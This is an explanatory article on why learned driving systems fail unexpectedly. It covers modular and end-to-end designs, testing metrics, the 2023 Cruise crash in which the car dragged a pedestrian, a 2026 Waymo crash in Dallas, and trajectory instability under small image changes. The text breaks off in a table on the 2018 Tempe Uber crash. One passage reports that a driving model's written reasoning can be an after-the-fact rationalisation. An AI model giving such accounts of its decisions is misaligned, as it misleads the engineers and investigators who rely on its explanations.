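# Unexplained failures of learned driving systems, and what can be found out about them

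## How does a learned driving system decide what to do?

A learned driving system is software that uses trained neural networks for some or all of the perceiving, predicting and planning involved in driving. A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. A training procedure sets these numbers by working through examples, and no programmer writes down the resulting rules. Such software already does a lot of driving. *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), by Waymo, a company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, reports that Waymo's robotaxis have covered more than 200 million miles with no human driver. Tesla's *Article 39*, a page of evidence for European regulators, reports over 6.5 billion miles driven with Full Self-Driving (Supervised) switched on and a human watching.

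Learned driving systems sometimes fail in ways that make no sense to people nearby, such as braking hard on an empty road. Whether anyone can find out why depends a good deal on the software's design. In a modular system, engineers build separate parts for perception, prediction and planning, and can inspect what passes between them. In an end-to-end system, they train the whole system together to turn sensor data into planned movement.

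### A pedestrian steps off the kerb

A car is travelling at 40 km/h when a woman steps off the kerb 25 metres ahead. The car covers about 11 metres a second and needs roughly 10 metres to stop under hard braking, so it has to start braking within about 1.3 seconds.

A modular system works in six steps (the figures here are only illustrative). In detection, a neural network uses camera images, often together with radar and lidar (laser ranging), to draw a box around something 1.7 metres tall at the edge of the road. Classification gives the box possible labels with confidences, say 0.93 for pedestrian and 0.05 for cyclist. Tracking links the box to boxes from earlier moments and computes a speed and heading, here 1.4 metres a second into the lane. Prediction uses that history to estimate what the pedestrian will do next, with perhaps an 80% chance of continuing to cross and a 20% chance of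 stepping back. Planning compares trajectories, the paths and speeds the car could take over the next few seconds, and gives each a penalty for collision risk, broken traffic rules and discomfort. The system chooses the trajectory with the lowest total penalty, in this case a firm stop. Control converts that trajectory into brake pressure and steering angle, and the cycle starts again a fraction of a second later.

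A person can read the output that each step passes to the next. If the car had hit her, an engineer could go through the stored outputs in order and look for the first wrong one. Maybe there was no box around her. Or maybe the box and label were right, but the tracker lost her for half a second and the prediction step treated her as standing still. This search finds the faulty part but doesn't fully explain the failure. If the classifier labelled her a plastic bag, the engineer can read that label, but the classifier is itself a neural network and its output doesn't include a reason.

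An end-to-end system given the same scene takes in camera frames and puts out a trajectory, with layers of arithmetic in between. The car may brake just as well, or better. But the system produces no box, label, track or forecast for the woman, and no table of costs, unless engineers have added outputs for them. Whatever the network has extracted about her is spread over many unlabelled internal values (activations). Motzkus and Bernhard (2026) point out in *Driving the Wrong Way* that a single unit in such a network typically responds to several unrelated things, so reading the activations one at a time tells an engineer little.

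By their account, this removes the interfaces for testing modules one by one. Developers then debug by repeatedly changing the training data and retraining, guided mainly by best guesses. Motzkus and Bernhard are proposing a tool for this problem and so have some reason to exaggerate it, but Tesla's experience supports their account. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads AI at Tesla, told a conference that the company used to work on a modular approach because it was "so much easier to debug", according to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. Tesla gave it up anyway because, he said, putting human values into code proved too difficult. For instance, it is awkward to write a rule for how far to cross the centre line around a deep puddle, but there are plenty of examples of people doing it.

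### Training

In imitation learning, the examples are recordings of human driving. The network proposes a trajectory for a recorded moment, and the training procedure measures how far it is from the one the human drove, then makes small changes to the network's parameters to reduce the difference. Tesla describes its own network as one that learns to imitate safe, high-quality human driving. Training scores only how closely the trajectory matches the human's, so a network that slows because it has detected a pedestrian gets the same score as one that slows because the car in front shows its brake lights. The network can therefore learn shortcuts, which are patterns that predict the right answer in the training data without being its cause.

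In reinforcement learning, the network drives in a simulator, and a reward function raises its score for progress and lowers it for collisions. Recordings of competent drivers seldom contain mistakes, but in a simulator the network can make its own and learn from the consequences. The simulator is the weak point because it differs from real driving, a gap that Motzkus and Bernhard still consider a foundational problem.

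A middle course is to keep the recordings of human driving but train the model to score many candidate trajectories instead of copying one. Some models choose from a fixed set of trajectories, and others generate new ones for each scene. The model estimates a score for each candidate that combines closeness to the human's path, progress along it, and penalties for collisions, leaving the drivable area and running traffic lights. It then picks the candidate with the highest score. In the kerb example, these scores would tell an engineer slightly more than a trajectory alone. The engineer could see, for instance, that the model had rated "carry on at 40" as almost free of collision risk, but the cause of that rating would still be somewhere in the activations.

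A vision-language-action model also uses written text. The chipmaker NVIDIA publishes a family of such models called Alpamayo. NVIDIA (2026) describes the largest, Alpamayo 2 Super, as having two networks. The first, a "reasoner" with 32 billion parameters, takes in camera video, the car's recent motion and any text instruction, and writes a short causal account of the situation. The second, with about 2 billion parameters, converts the reasoner's internal representation into 64 waypoints, a tenth of a second apart. In the kerb scene, the reasoner might write that the car is slowing for a pedestrian entering its lane.

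A driving system's written reasoning seems to be the output that end-to-end systems lack, and NVIDIA recommends using it to work out whether a failure began in perception, reasoning or action. It helps only if the text reflects what produced the trajectory. In *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought*, a survey of 171 papers, NVIDIA researchers Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn that such text can be a rationalisation after the fact, particularly where a separate planner or action network produced the movement.

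### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

Developers test these models in two ways. An open-loop test compares the model's plan with a recording. A common measure, and the one NVIDIA uses, takes six trajectories from the model, computes each one's average distance from the path the human really drove, and keeps the best:

$$\text{minADE}_6 = \min_{k=1,\dots,6}\ \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left\lVert \hat{p}^{(k)}_t - p_t \right\rVert$$

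Here $\hat{p}^{(k)}_t$ is the position at waypoint $t$ in the model's $k$-th trajectory and $p_t$ is the recorded position. Five bad plans do not worsen the score if the sixth is good, although a car can only drive one. The measure also leaves out the consequences of an error. At 40 km/h, a plan that begins braking a tenth of a second late stops about 1.1 metres further on, and the score is the same whether or not the woman is standing in that metre.

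In a closed-loop test, the simulator carries out the planned movement, works out what the cameras would now show, and queries the model again. Small errors can therefore build on one another, as they do on the road. In some simulators, the surrounding traffic also reacts to the car. Waymo compares open-loop simulation to stepping into a video replay, where the surrounding traffic moves but doesn't react to the car.

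NVIDIA's published scores show how far open-loop and closed-loop results can diverge. From the first Alpamayo model to version 1.5, the open-loop error fell by a quarter, from 1.22 to 0.916 metres, while the closed-loop score nearly doubled, from 0.73 to 1.37. Alpamayo 2 Super has more than three times the parameters of version 1.5. Its open-loop error was half a centimetre lower, at 0.911 metres, and its closed-loop score rose from 1.37 ± 0.10 to 1.50 ± 0.13, a difference within the stated margins. A good open-loop result is therefore rather weak evidence about what a model will do once its own actions start to change the scene.

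### Supervised and driverless

A system's architecture is separate from the question of who is responsible for the driving. The SAE J3016 standard sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5, of which Levels 2 and 4 matter most here. At Level 2, the software steers, accelerates and brakes, but a human driver must watch the road and intervene. At Level 4, the system does all of the driving within set limits (certain cities, certain weather) and needs no human to take over. Tesla, quoting the standard, stresses that a level expresses "the design intention for the feature" and does not measure how capable the technology is.

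Much the same software can be Level 2 in one car and driverless in another. Tesla's robotaxis, for example, run without drivers in eight American cities. According to techAU's *Tesla FSD V15 is rolling out with new Reality View*, Elluswamy has said that version 15 of Full Self-Driving brings the same software to customers' cars. Those cars would still have to join Tesla's geofences and fleet management before any could go driverless.

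A service called a robotaxi may still have a human supervisor behind the wheel, as did the one that the British company Wayve and the ride-hailing firm Uber opened in London in September 2026. During a demonstration, an operator briefly took back control at an intersection near Big Ben, according to The Straits Times' *Uber, Wayve launch London's first robotaxi service*. Such an intervention stops an error that would continue in a driverless car, so nobody on the street learns what the software would have done next.

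### What the companies disclose

Waymo's current system fits neither of the two designs neatly. In Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), the company describes a large model whose parts pass one another embeddings, long lists of numbers without labels, and which engineers can train end to end. The same model also puts out structured descriptions of objects and of the road layout. The version in the car is a smaller "student" that learns from the large "teacher". A separate validation layer on board then checks every trajectory the model proposes, against physical limits and traffic law among other things. In an interview for Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai, who heads Waymo's onboard software, gave the reason: even the best AI models still hallucinate. (Waymo also competes with companies that rely on a single end-to-end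 network, so this is partly a sales argument.)

The structured outputs let Waymo's engineers inspect much of what they could not see in a pure end-to-end design. A correct entry for the woman at the kerb would show that the system had detected her, but not that the trajectory depended on that entry, because the system passes on embeddings along with the object list.

Tesla describes its architecture more plainly. Its release notes for version 15, reprinted in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026), announce upgrades to "every part of the end-to-end driving network" and a driver display that shows one generated view of the street, replacing the explicit model signals behind the old display. A separate model of roughly 1 billion parameters generates that view, while a model of 3 billion drives the car, according to Teslarati's *Tesla FSD v15's 'Reality View' has one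 complaint* (2026). The two models share a vision encoder, the network that first processes the camera images. A pedestrian on the screen is therefore decent evidence that the shared encoder detected her, but much weaker evidence about how the driving model used that information. Tesla has built tools for interpreting its network, according to Teslarati's report on a talk by Elluswamy, but outsiders cannot use them to analyze a crash.

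NVIDIA's DRIVE AV software, which is in the new Mercedes-Benz CLA, runs two systems in parallel. According to NVIDIA, an end-to-end stack does the core driving and a classical stack provides safety limits. NVIDIA is also the most open of the three. Anyone with a large enough graphics processor can download and run Alpamayo 2 Super, although its training data, about 115,000 hours of video, are private. It is less clear what runs in the cars. On its product page, NVIDIA describes Alpamayo as deployed in DRIVE AV, but in its August 2026 fact sheet, it calls the published models cloud models and expects the first production cars with reduced versions around late 2026 or early 2027.

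An outsider can sketch a block diagram of each system from documents like these. But explaining a single decision by a particular car requires that car's data and its exact software version, which the company holds.

### Inscrutable to whom?

People who call a driving system's failure inexplicable can mean different things, depending on who is trying to explain it. A bystander cannot explain a failure if the car's visible movements do not suggest its cause. An outside investigator, such as a regulator or a court's expert, cannot explain it if the records that the car kept and the company handed over are not enough to establish the cause. The developer cannot explain it if, even with the full log, the software and a simulator to rerun the scene, its engineers cannot tell what produced the trajectory.

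Developers can often explain failures that outsiders cannot. If a modular car stops on an empty road, the drivers behind it won't know why, but its developer may need only ten minutes with the log to find that the system detected an object that wasn't there. An investigator who never gets the log can't find the cause, whether or not the car uses neural networks. The best guesses that Motzkus and Bernhard describe arise because developers themselves have difficulty explaining a failure, which more transparency towards the public wouldn't solve.

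Many of the best-known failures come from modular systems with learned parts. In 2023, for example, a robotaxi of the company Cruise hit a pedestrian, stopped, and then drove on with her underneath. Tesla's older crashes also predate its use of end-to-end networks, which Full Self-Driving adopted only with version 12. Such cases are evidence about end-to-end systems only if someone shows that the fault lay in something both designs share, such as a trained network that misreads a rare sight. If the fault lay in a hand-written rule about what to do next, the case is mostly evidence about how engineers write rules.

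## Why did a robotaxi stop after hitting a pedestrian and then drive on with her underneath?

The Cruise robotaxi drove on because its software had classed a frontal collision as a side collision. Cruise had programmed the car to pull over after a side collision, whereas after a frontal one it would have made an emergency stop and stayed where it was. Because of an error in its map, the software also did not register that the car was already in the outermost lane.

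Cruise (2024) released most of the public evidence about the crash in a filing with California's utilities regulator. The filing includes a partly redacted analysis by Exponent, an engineering consultancy that Cruise hired to find the technical cause. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) merges Exponent's timelines into one and draws safety lessons from them, a task Exponent had left out of its scope.

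### Up to the impact

On the evening of 2 October 2023, the Cruise car was waiting at a red light in San Francisco with nobody on board. A Nissan with a human driver was in the lane to its left. When the light turned green, both cars pulled away. A woman then stepped into the crosswalk on the far side of the junction, against a "Do Not Walk" signal, and walked through the Cruise car's lane into the Nissan's. The times below are measured from the moment the Cruise car hit her.

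| Seconds | Event | Cruise car's speed |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | She steps into the crosswalk | 5.5 mph |
| −5.3 | She leaves the Cruise car's lane | 13.5 mph |
| −4.7 | She pauses in the Nissan's lane, facing oncoming traffic | about 15 mph |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her | 17.6 mph |
| −2.0 | The Cruise car's software loses track of her | about 17.6 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane | 18.4 mph |
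| −0.25 | The software sends braking and steering commands | 19.1 mph |
| 0 | The front bumper hits her | 18.6 mph |
| +0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her | slowing |
| +1.78 | The car comes to a stop | 0 |
| +1.83 | The car moves off again | up to 7.7 mph |
| +5.8 | Wheel slip triggers a fault response | slowing |
| +8.8 | The car stops for good | 0 |

The car's lidar detected her 38 seconds before the impact, and the software correctly labelled her a pedestrian and tracked her across the car's lane. The car kept speeding up throughout, and its speed more than doubled in the 2.6 seconds she spent in its lane.

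Koopman traces this acceleration to a learned forecast. Cruise's prediction part was a neural network, and it forecast that the woman would be out of the way by the time the car arrived. (Exponent calls this network "end-to-end", but the term covers only the prediction part of a modular system.)

The car correctly forecast that she would clear its lane, but Koopman thinks it was a mistake to gain so much speed based on a forecast. California law requires drivers approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk to reduce speed, and a car that speeds up instead has less time to react to anything unexpected. For instance, if she had noticed the Nissan coming, she might have run back into the Cruise car's path.

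The software already had the information to anticipate that the Nissan might hit the woman. At 4.8 seconds before the impact, its predicted paths for the two were consistent with a collision. But Exponent found that the planner did not consider whether they might hit each other. It apparently checked their paths only against the robotaxi's own trajectory. The robotaxi shifted slightly to the right within its lane, possibly because of the woman, and otherwise carried on. Explaining this part of the failure doesn't require studying the inside of a neural network.

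The Nissan hit her at 21.7 mph without braking first. She stayed on its bonnet and then its roof for about 1.7 seconds while it swerved left and then right. The Cruise car's software stopped tracking her 0.9 seconds after that first impact, then recognised her only intermittently. Exponent's public text gives no reason for this, but a person tumbling over a car roof looks and moves very little like a person crossing a road. The software no longer connected whatever was ahead with the pedestrian it had followed for more than half a minute. According to Koopman, Cruise staff later used words such as "unrealistic" about tracking someone through an impact like this one. Koopman replies that a system can at least treat a pedestrian who has vanished a few feet away as still nearby.

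She landed face down, 21.5 feet (6.55 metres) in front of the car. The software detected an unknown object and some occupied space. It predicted an imminent collision 0.41 seconds before impact and sent its first braking command 0.25 seconds before impact, which slowed the car by only half a mile an hour before the bumper hit her. Even this late braking happened only because the software was sensibly designed to brake for occupied space without identifying what was there.

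### After the impact

Cruise's collision software monitored several streams of data for signs of contact and registered a possible collision when those signs exceeded a threshold. It then estimated how severe the collision was from factors including the type of object and the side of the car the object hit. That estimate determined how the car should stop.

The software distinguished only two types of object: motor vehicles or other large objects, and everything else. It treated everything else as a vulnerable road user, meaning a person outside a vehicle. It responded to an unidentified object as it would to a pedestrian, so it made no difference at this point that it had stopped recognising the woman as one. Exponent therefore rules out the lost classification as a cause of the dragging.

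To decide which side of the car had been hit, the software checked where it had tracked the object just before impact. The car's body blocked the lidar sensors' view of most of the area near the bumper, so they detected only one of the woman's legs, which was bent up and out towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car, recorded a side collision, and chose what Cruise called an "outermost lane stop" instead of an emergency stop. Exponent names the incorrect collision classification as the root cause of the car's second movement. Presumably Cruise treated side collisions differently because a person hit by the side of a car is less likely to be under it.

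The pull-over was meant to bring the car to a minimal risk condition, the stable stopped state that engineers design an automated car to reach when something goes wrong. Another driver may run into a car that stops in a live lane, so moving to the side first often makes sense. But Koopman points out that the remaining risk need not be minimal in any objective sense, because SAE J3016, the standard that defines the term, requires only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. With someone trapped underneath, pulling over is much more dangerous than staying in the lane. Koopman suspects that public anger over stranded robotaxis blocking San Francisco's streets had pushed Cruise's designers towards clearing the lane quickly.

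The car didn't need to move even for that purpose. It had stopped in the outermost lane, with a bike lane to its right. But Cruise's semantic map, which stores labels for features such as lanes and their edges, had the wrong label for this lane's edge, so the software did not accept the spot as a place to stop. In its statement about the crash, Cruise describes the map error as a contributing factor, not a leading cause. Still, on Exponent's account, the dragging seems to have required both errors. With a correct map, the car would presumably have stayed put even after misjudging which side the impact was on.

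The car moved off a twentieth of a second after stopping. The stop was just the end of the braking, and the software did not use it to check what the car had hit or to wait for remote assistance, the staff who respond to driverless cars' requests or guide them. They connected within five seconds of the impact, but the car was already pulling over. One of them later described seeing the woman on the bonnet and being able to "see and hear the bumps". Koopman argues that after any detected collision the car should wait briefly for a person to look, and should not move until it has located every nearby pedestrian, including anyone underneath it. This would block some traffic.

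The car dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres). Her feet and lower legs stayed in view of its left side camera throughout, and the software briefly detected her legs but never classified or tracked them. Then her body began to hold the car back. Traction control activated at 3.8 seconds, and the left rear wheel's rotation increasingly differed from that of the other three. At 5.8 seconds, the mismatch put the car into a degraded state, one of five levels Cruise used to rank how well a car could still drive after a malfunction. Exponent writes that this triggered an immediate stop, but Koopman points out that, under Cruise's own definitions, a car at this level slows down gradually. This one took three more seconds to stop.

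The car began dragging the pedestrian because of a mistaken diagnosis by its software, which had not detected that a person was underneath. According to Luu's notes on the law firm Quinn Emanuel's report in the same filing, Cruise's engineers found the next day that the software had flagged a failed wheel-speed sensor, and that without that flag the car could have continued for up to 100 feet. As far as Exponent could tell, no sensor had failed, so the car stopped because of a second mistaken diagnosis.

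### A failure with nothing broken

Exponent expressly identifies only the prediction network as learned. The collision response it describes, with thresholds, object classes, severity levels and a prescribed manoeuvre for each case, is a set of hand-written rules. The degraded states were also a fixed list, and the lane edge was a label on a map. The detection and tracking are harder to classify because Cruise blacked out most of their description. Systems of this kind nearly always use neural networks for detection, so a learned part probably contributed to losing track of the woman. But the decision to drive on came from rules that worked as Cruise had written them and received a wrong position and a wrong map label.

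This is why Exponent found no failed sensor, actuator or computer and no software fault that could have contributed to the crash. It inspected the car and went through 19 work orders from the previous three and a half months. On the morning of the crash, the car generated a request to recalibrate its right front camera. Technicians cleaned the sensor and ran calibration tests, which confirmed that they had solved the problem.

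Safety engineers call such a hazard a functional insufficiency, meaning that no part has broken and the software runs as designed, but the design cannot cope with the situation. (An international standard, ISO 21448, deals with such hazards.) Unlike a burst brake line, which is a fault, collision software that relies on lidar tracks has a functional insufficiency if the lidar cannot see where a person ends up after a frontal impact. Koopman takes Exponent's finding as a reason to look harder for such insufficiencies, because a car can have them and still pass every check for defects. The finding is also rather generous to Cruise, because a mislabelled lane edge is an error in the data, whether or not anyone counts it as a software fault. Cruise changed the software after the crash and recalled 950 vehicles in November 2023.

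Engineers could trace step by step why the car stopped after hitting a woman and then drove on over her, because it had logged the data its parts passed to one another. Someone watching from the pavement would have seen no sensible reason for it. Exponent's engineers replayed the car's perception, prediction and planning data frame by frame in Webviz, a visualisation tool that Cruise had built. They could see when the track broke off, which side of the car the software had assigned the impact to, and when the degraded state began. Cruise's own engineers were faster. By noon on 3 October, less than fifteen hours after the crash, they were presenting a chart of the car's movements and could explain why it had stopped after 20 feet, according to Luu's notes.

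The same 20 feet of movement would have been much harder to explain in a pure end-to-end system, which would not have stored a classification of "side collision". Even with Cruise's log, the public explanation mostly covers what passed between the parts of the system. For example, it gives the moment when the tracker lost the woman, but not what in the perception software caused this.

### Could the car have avoided hitting her?

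Cruise says that its car "unavoidably" struck the woman. Exponent is more cautious and concludes that the collision "may not have been avoidable".

Exponent bases its argument partly on human reaction times. It assumes that a driver takes 2 to 3 seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night, and that braking to a stop from this speed takes another 1.1 to 1.2 seconds. The driver would therefore need at least 3.1 seconds, but the Cruise car hit the woman only 2.9 seconds after the Nissan did. A driver who reacted only once she was lying in the lane would have had 0.78 seconds, far too little even for an expected hazard.

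Koopman replies that the car was not a human driver, and that companies advertise robotaxis partly on their fast reactions. By Exponent's own calculation, the car would have missed her if its software had requested braking no later than 0.78 seconds before the impact, which was when she landed. At 18.4 mph (8.23 metres a second), stopping within 6.55 metres takes an average deceleration of

$$a = \frac{v^2}{2d} = \frac{8.23^2}{2 \times 6.55} \approx 5.2\ \text{m/s}^2$$

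or about half the acceleration of gravity. The figure rises somewhat once the delay in the brakes is included, but ordinary brakes can manage it. However, the calculation leaves no time for the software to detect her and decide to brake. Koopman is right that the laws of physics allowed the car to stop, but only if it reacted instantly. With a realistic delay, it would have hit her more slowly. Exponent agrees that earlier braking could have reduced the severity, but did not work out by how much.

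Koopman has a better case about the two seconds before she landed. Exponent suggests that the Cruise car might have hit her even if its software had reacted to the Nissan hitting her. That is hard to reconcile with Exponent's own measurements. The Cruise car travelled roughly 23 metres between the two impacts. At 17.6 mph, it could have waited a second, braked at half the acceleration of gravity and still stopped several metres short of her. Exponent also accepts that some human drivers would have noticed the impact in the next lane and braked or swerved.

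Koopman's broader complaint is that Exponent keeps changing the standard of comparison. It compares the car to a highly proficient robot when the car accelerates towards a pedestrian because it has calculated that she will be gone in time, but to a reasonable human being when the car brakes too late. On the figures available, a typical human driver would probably have hit her too. A computer that braked as soon as it detected a car hitting a pedestrian in the next lane would probably have avoided her, but Cruise's software did not do that.

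The Nissan's driver, who fled, is still to blame for the first collision, and the police judged that driver most at fault, according to Luu's notes. But a robotaxi will regularly encounter the results of other people's mistakes, so its safety depends partly on how it responds to them.

### Cruise's hand in the evidence

Nearly all of this depends on material from Cruise. Exponent worked for the company, used its logs and documents, and talked to its engineers throughout. It says it cannot guarantee that the material was accurate or complete, and that it did not have time to evaluate every relevant part of the software. Cruise describes Exponent's findings as consistent with its own earlier root cause analysis, but Exponent reviewed that analysis, so the two results are not quite independent.

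Cruise then removed what it considered confidential business information. The missing parts include the software version, most of the description of the perception system, and nearly all of several pages about the impact and the movement that followed. Readers can follow Exponent's sequence but cannot check it against the data. They can still find occasional inconsistencies in the text, such as when the Nissan's brake lights come on. This happens 0.1 seconds after the Nissan hits the woman in the summary, but 0.1 seconds after she comes off the car in the detailed reconstruction, which is more than a second and a half later.

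Koopman recommends assuming that both documents in the filing present Cruise as favourably as possible. Cruise had not pointed out the dragging in its first briefings to state and federal regulators. On Koopman's assumption, the findings that embarrass the company deserve more trust than those that help it. Cruise had no obvious motive to invent a misjudged collision or a mislabelled map, but it had good reason to want the first impact to look unavoidable. The account of why the car drove on is therefore fairly reliable, more so than the account of why it could not have braked earlier.

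### The Dallas crash of August 2026

A Waymo robotaxi was in a similar collision in Dallas on a Friday night in August 2026. A man was crossing Maple Avenue outside a crosswalk when an SUV hit him and pushed him into a Waymo travelling in the opposite direction, according to the police account in FOX 4's *Pedestrian struck by 2 vehicles, including Waymo*. The police said the Waymo stopped. The man later died in hospital.

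Most of what is known about the car's behaviour before the impact comes from Waymo. The company told CBS News (*Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo*) that the car had detected the man in advance and slowed to about 5 mph, and that he struck its left rear. CBS News also reports a preliminary police account, in which he fell into the lane and the Waymo hit him. *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)* (Alvarez, 2026) adds that, according to the company, the car was doing about 24 mph when it detected the man some 150 feet ahead on the far side of the road, and began to slow in case he crossed into its lane. Waymo also says that the car stopped immediately after the collision, and none of these reports mentions any movement after that.

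If Waymo's figures are right, its car slowed for a pedestrian who was not yet in its lane, whereas Cruise's car sped up while a pedestrian was in its lane. Slowing from 24 to 5 mph over 150 feet takes a deceleration of only about 1.2 m/s², so the Waymo car wouldn't have had to brake hard. At 5 mph, a car has roughly a fourteenth of the kinetic energy it would have at 18.6 mph, the speed at which the Cruise car hit the woman. The man still died, after an SUV doing about 35 mph had thrown him some 30 feet. According to the Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026), Waymo did not appear to be at fault.

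One crash does not show that Waymo has solved the problem that Cruise had. The Waymo had a clear reason to slow down, because the man in Dallas might still have walked into its lane, while the woman in San Francisco had already left the Cruise car's lane. The man also hit the side of the Waymo near the back, so its software did not have to work out whether someone was lying under the front bumper. The explanation that the car slowed in case he crossed is Waymo's own interpretation of its software's behaviour, and Waymo published it without the kind of frame-by-frame data that Exponent could examine in the Cruise case.

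## Why do such errors look arbitrary to people watching?

The Cruise car drove on because its software had put a collision in the wrong one of two categories. In many strange-looking errors, a small difference inside the software similarly switches the car to a completely different course of action. People on the street see only the car's movement and reasonably expect a big change in it to have a big cause.

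### Near-ties

Suppose a car is waiting in a side road to turn into traffic. Its software scores two candidate trajectories, "wait" at 0.51 and "go" at 0.49, so the car waits. A tenth of a second later, a slightly different camera image moves 0.02 from one score to the other. "Go" now leads by 0.51 to 0.49, and the car pulls out. If "go" means accelerating at 2 m/s², the planned position six seconds ahead has jumped by 36 metres. In symbols, the software drives the trajectory $\tau_{k^*}$, where

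$$k^{*} = \arg\max_{k}\, s_k$$

and $s_k$ is the score of candidate $k$. Each score may vary smoothly with the image, but the chosen trajectory jumps wherever two scores cross.

Blending the two options would remove the jump, but the car would then roll slowly into the path of oncoming traffic. A network that outputs only one trajectory has a similar problem, because it cannot represent several different but sensible ways to drive. *Designing Versatile Samples for Learned Trajectory Scoring* (2026) lists this as one weakness of early end-to-end systems.

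The software chooses between waiting and going ten times a second. While the scores are nearly tied, its choices might be wait, go, wait, go, go, wait. Each "go" adds 0.2 m/s, which the next "wait" removes, so the car twitches or edges out half a metre and stops. The driver behind sees nothing on the road that would explain this. *The Irrational Machine* (2025) describes the same problem, "tie-break thrash", in a simpler path planner, where even rounding errors can flip the first step from left to right.

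Song, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Shake the Wheel*, blame this step for unstable plans in end-to-end models that pick the top-scoring trajectory afresh each time. Their system, MomAD, first picks the candidate that stays closest to the previous plan, then uses information from earlier planning to refine it. On a set of turning scenes, it reduced collisions over a six-second plan by 26% compared with an earlier model, SparseDrive. The gap between successive plans shrank by about a third. (The set has only 17 scenes, and the collisions are between plans and recorded traffic.)

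Any smoothing delays the car's response. If the software may switch only after a new option has led for half a second, a car at 40 km/h travels another 5.6 metres on the old plan. That hardly matters when the new option is a slightly better lane position, but it matters a lot when a pedestrian has just stepped off the kerb. *Not All History Helps* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2026) shows a case in which MomAD carries an outdated plan forward until, six seconds ahead, it overlaps with another vehicle. An earlier plan is the model's own prediction, errors included, and it is most misleading when the car has just begun to brake, stop or restart. The paper's own system learns how much weight to give the previous plan, and it did better with one past frame than with two or four. Engineers can therefore reduce the twitching, but with too much smoothing the car continues on its old plan for no visible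 reason.

### How little it takes

In *Lost in Fog*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) measured how much small image changes alter a real model's plans. Both work at NVIDIA, and they tested the company's Alpamayo R1, a vision-language-action model with 10 billion parameters. They altered the images in 1,996 recorded clips in eight ways: darkening, brightening, light fog, heavy fog, and four strengths of random noise.

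The mildest noise, meant to resemble that of an ordinary camera sensor, raised the average distance from the human driver's path only from 2.00 to 2.01 metres. Yet 18.8% of the plans differed by more than 5 metres from the plan for the same clip without noise. With the strongest noise, 70.6% did, and the average distance from the human's path was still only 2.30 metres. Presumably many plans moved a long way without ending up much further from the human's path, and some moved closer to it.

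The 5 metres are less dramatic than they sound. The measure combines the displacements of all 64 waypoints into one number by adding their squares and taking the square root, so a typical waypoint has moved by

$$\frac{5}{\sqrt{64}} \approx 0.6\ \text{metres}.$$

Priyadershi and Frtunikj write that shifts above this threshold are enough to cross several lanes at highway speed, but that doesn't follow. Some shifts were much larger than the threshold, though. In *When and How Severely* (2026), a second analysis of the same data, they took the 5,443 comparisons in which the model's written explanation also changed and sorted the shifts into six bands. The mean shift was 5.3 metres in the lowest band and 124.2 metres, or about 15 metres per waypoint, in the highest.

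They take the bands as a sign that the model jumps between separate outcomes instead of changing gradually. That would fit the side-road example, but describing a smooth, lopsided distribution can also require several bell curves. Better evidence for near-ties is that the sensitivity depends on the scene. In 26.5% of the clips, none of the eight alterations changed the explanation, while in 2.5% all of them did.

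These tests were open-loop and used artificial changes, so on the road the next plan might undo a shift within a tenth of a second or build on it. Priyadershi and Frtunikj did not test deliberate attacks, in which someone calculates the image change that does the most damage. They say earlier research on such attacks has mostly measured whether a system misreads a sign or misses an object, and seldom where the car would then have gone.

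### People who disappear from view

A driver who sees a child run behind a parked van knows that the child is still there, but a driving model may keep no record of people it can no longer detect. It may slow down for a visible pedestrian and then speed up once a van hides her, which looks reckless to anyone who can still see her.

In nuScenes, a standard collection of 1,000 driving scenes, about 30% of road users are completely hidden from the sensors at any given moment, according to Papais, Wang and colleagues (2026) in *BeyondSight*. They think models forget these road users largely because of the training data. Developers usually filter out labels for anything that reflects no lidar pulses, so a hidden pedestrian has no label, and a model that still predicts her gets a penalty for a false detection.

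Papais and colleagues filled these gaps by estimating where hidden road users had been, which raised the number of labelled boxes from 932,000 to 1.33 million. They then built a model that keeps track of each road user over time, even without new visual evidence. Its score for detecting hidden road users rose from 0 to 0.249 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is still low, and its average planning error fell from 0.61 to 0.54 metres. The test leaves out abrupt hidden movements, such as the child turning round behind the van, because nobody can reconstruct them reliably from the recording.

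Another problem for vision-language-action models is that a longer memory takes much more computation. Yan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Autonomous Driving Agent with Language-based Memory*, give the example of a model with four cameras, each supplying ten images a second. At 200 tokens (units of input) per image, 0.4 seconds of history takes 3,200 tokens. Four seconds takes 32,000, and the computation in the network's attention step, which compares every token with every other, rises a hundredfold. With only 0.4 seconds of history, a cyclist hidden behind a bus for half a second no longer appears in the input. Yan and colleagues instead train the model to write short notes about important objects and reread them later, which covers about ten seconds.

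A model can keep a hidden object in memory and still get its position wrong. *iSEE* (2026) presents a model built to track objects while they are hidden, and documents cases in which the predicted position freezes while the object moves, or moves while the object stays still. The Cruise car's software showed a related weakness when it lost a woman it had tracked for more than half a minute.

### Tempe, 2018

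Software can also lose what it has learned about a person while still detecting her. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group, a modified Volvo XC90, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona, where there was no crosswalk. Uber's software was driving, and an operator sat behind the wheel to supervise. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates major transport accidents, set out the software's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

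| Seconds before impact | Speed | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 mph | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 mph | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 mph | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 mph | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 mph | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 mph | Bicycle | Stationary |
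| 2.5 | 44.6 mph | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
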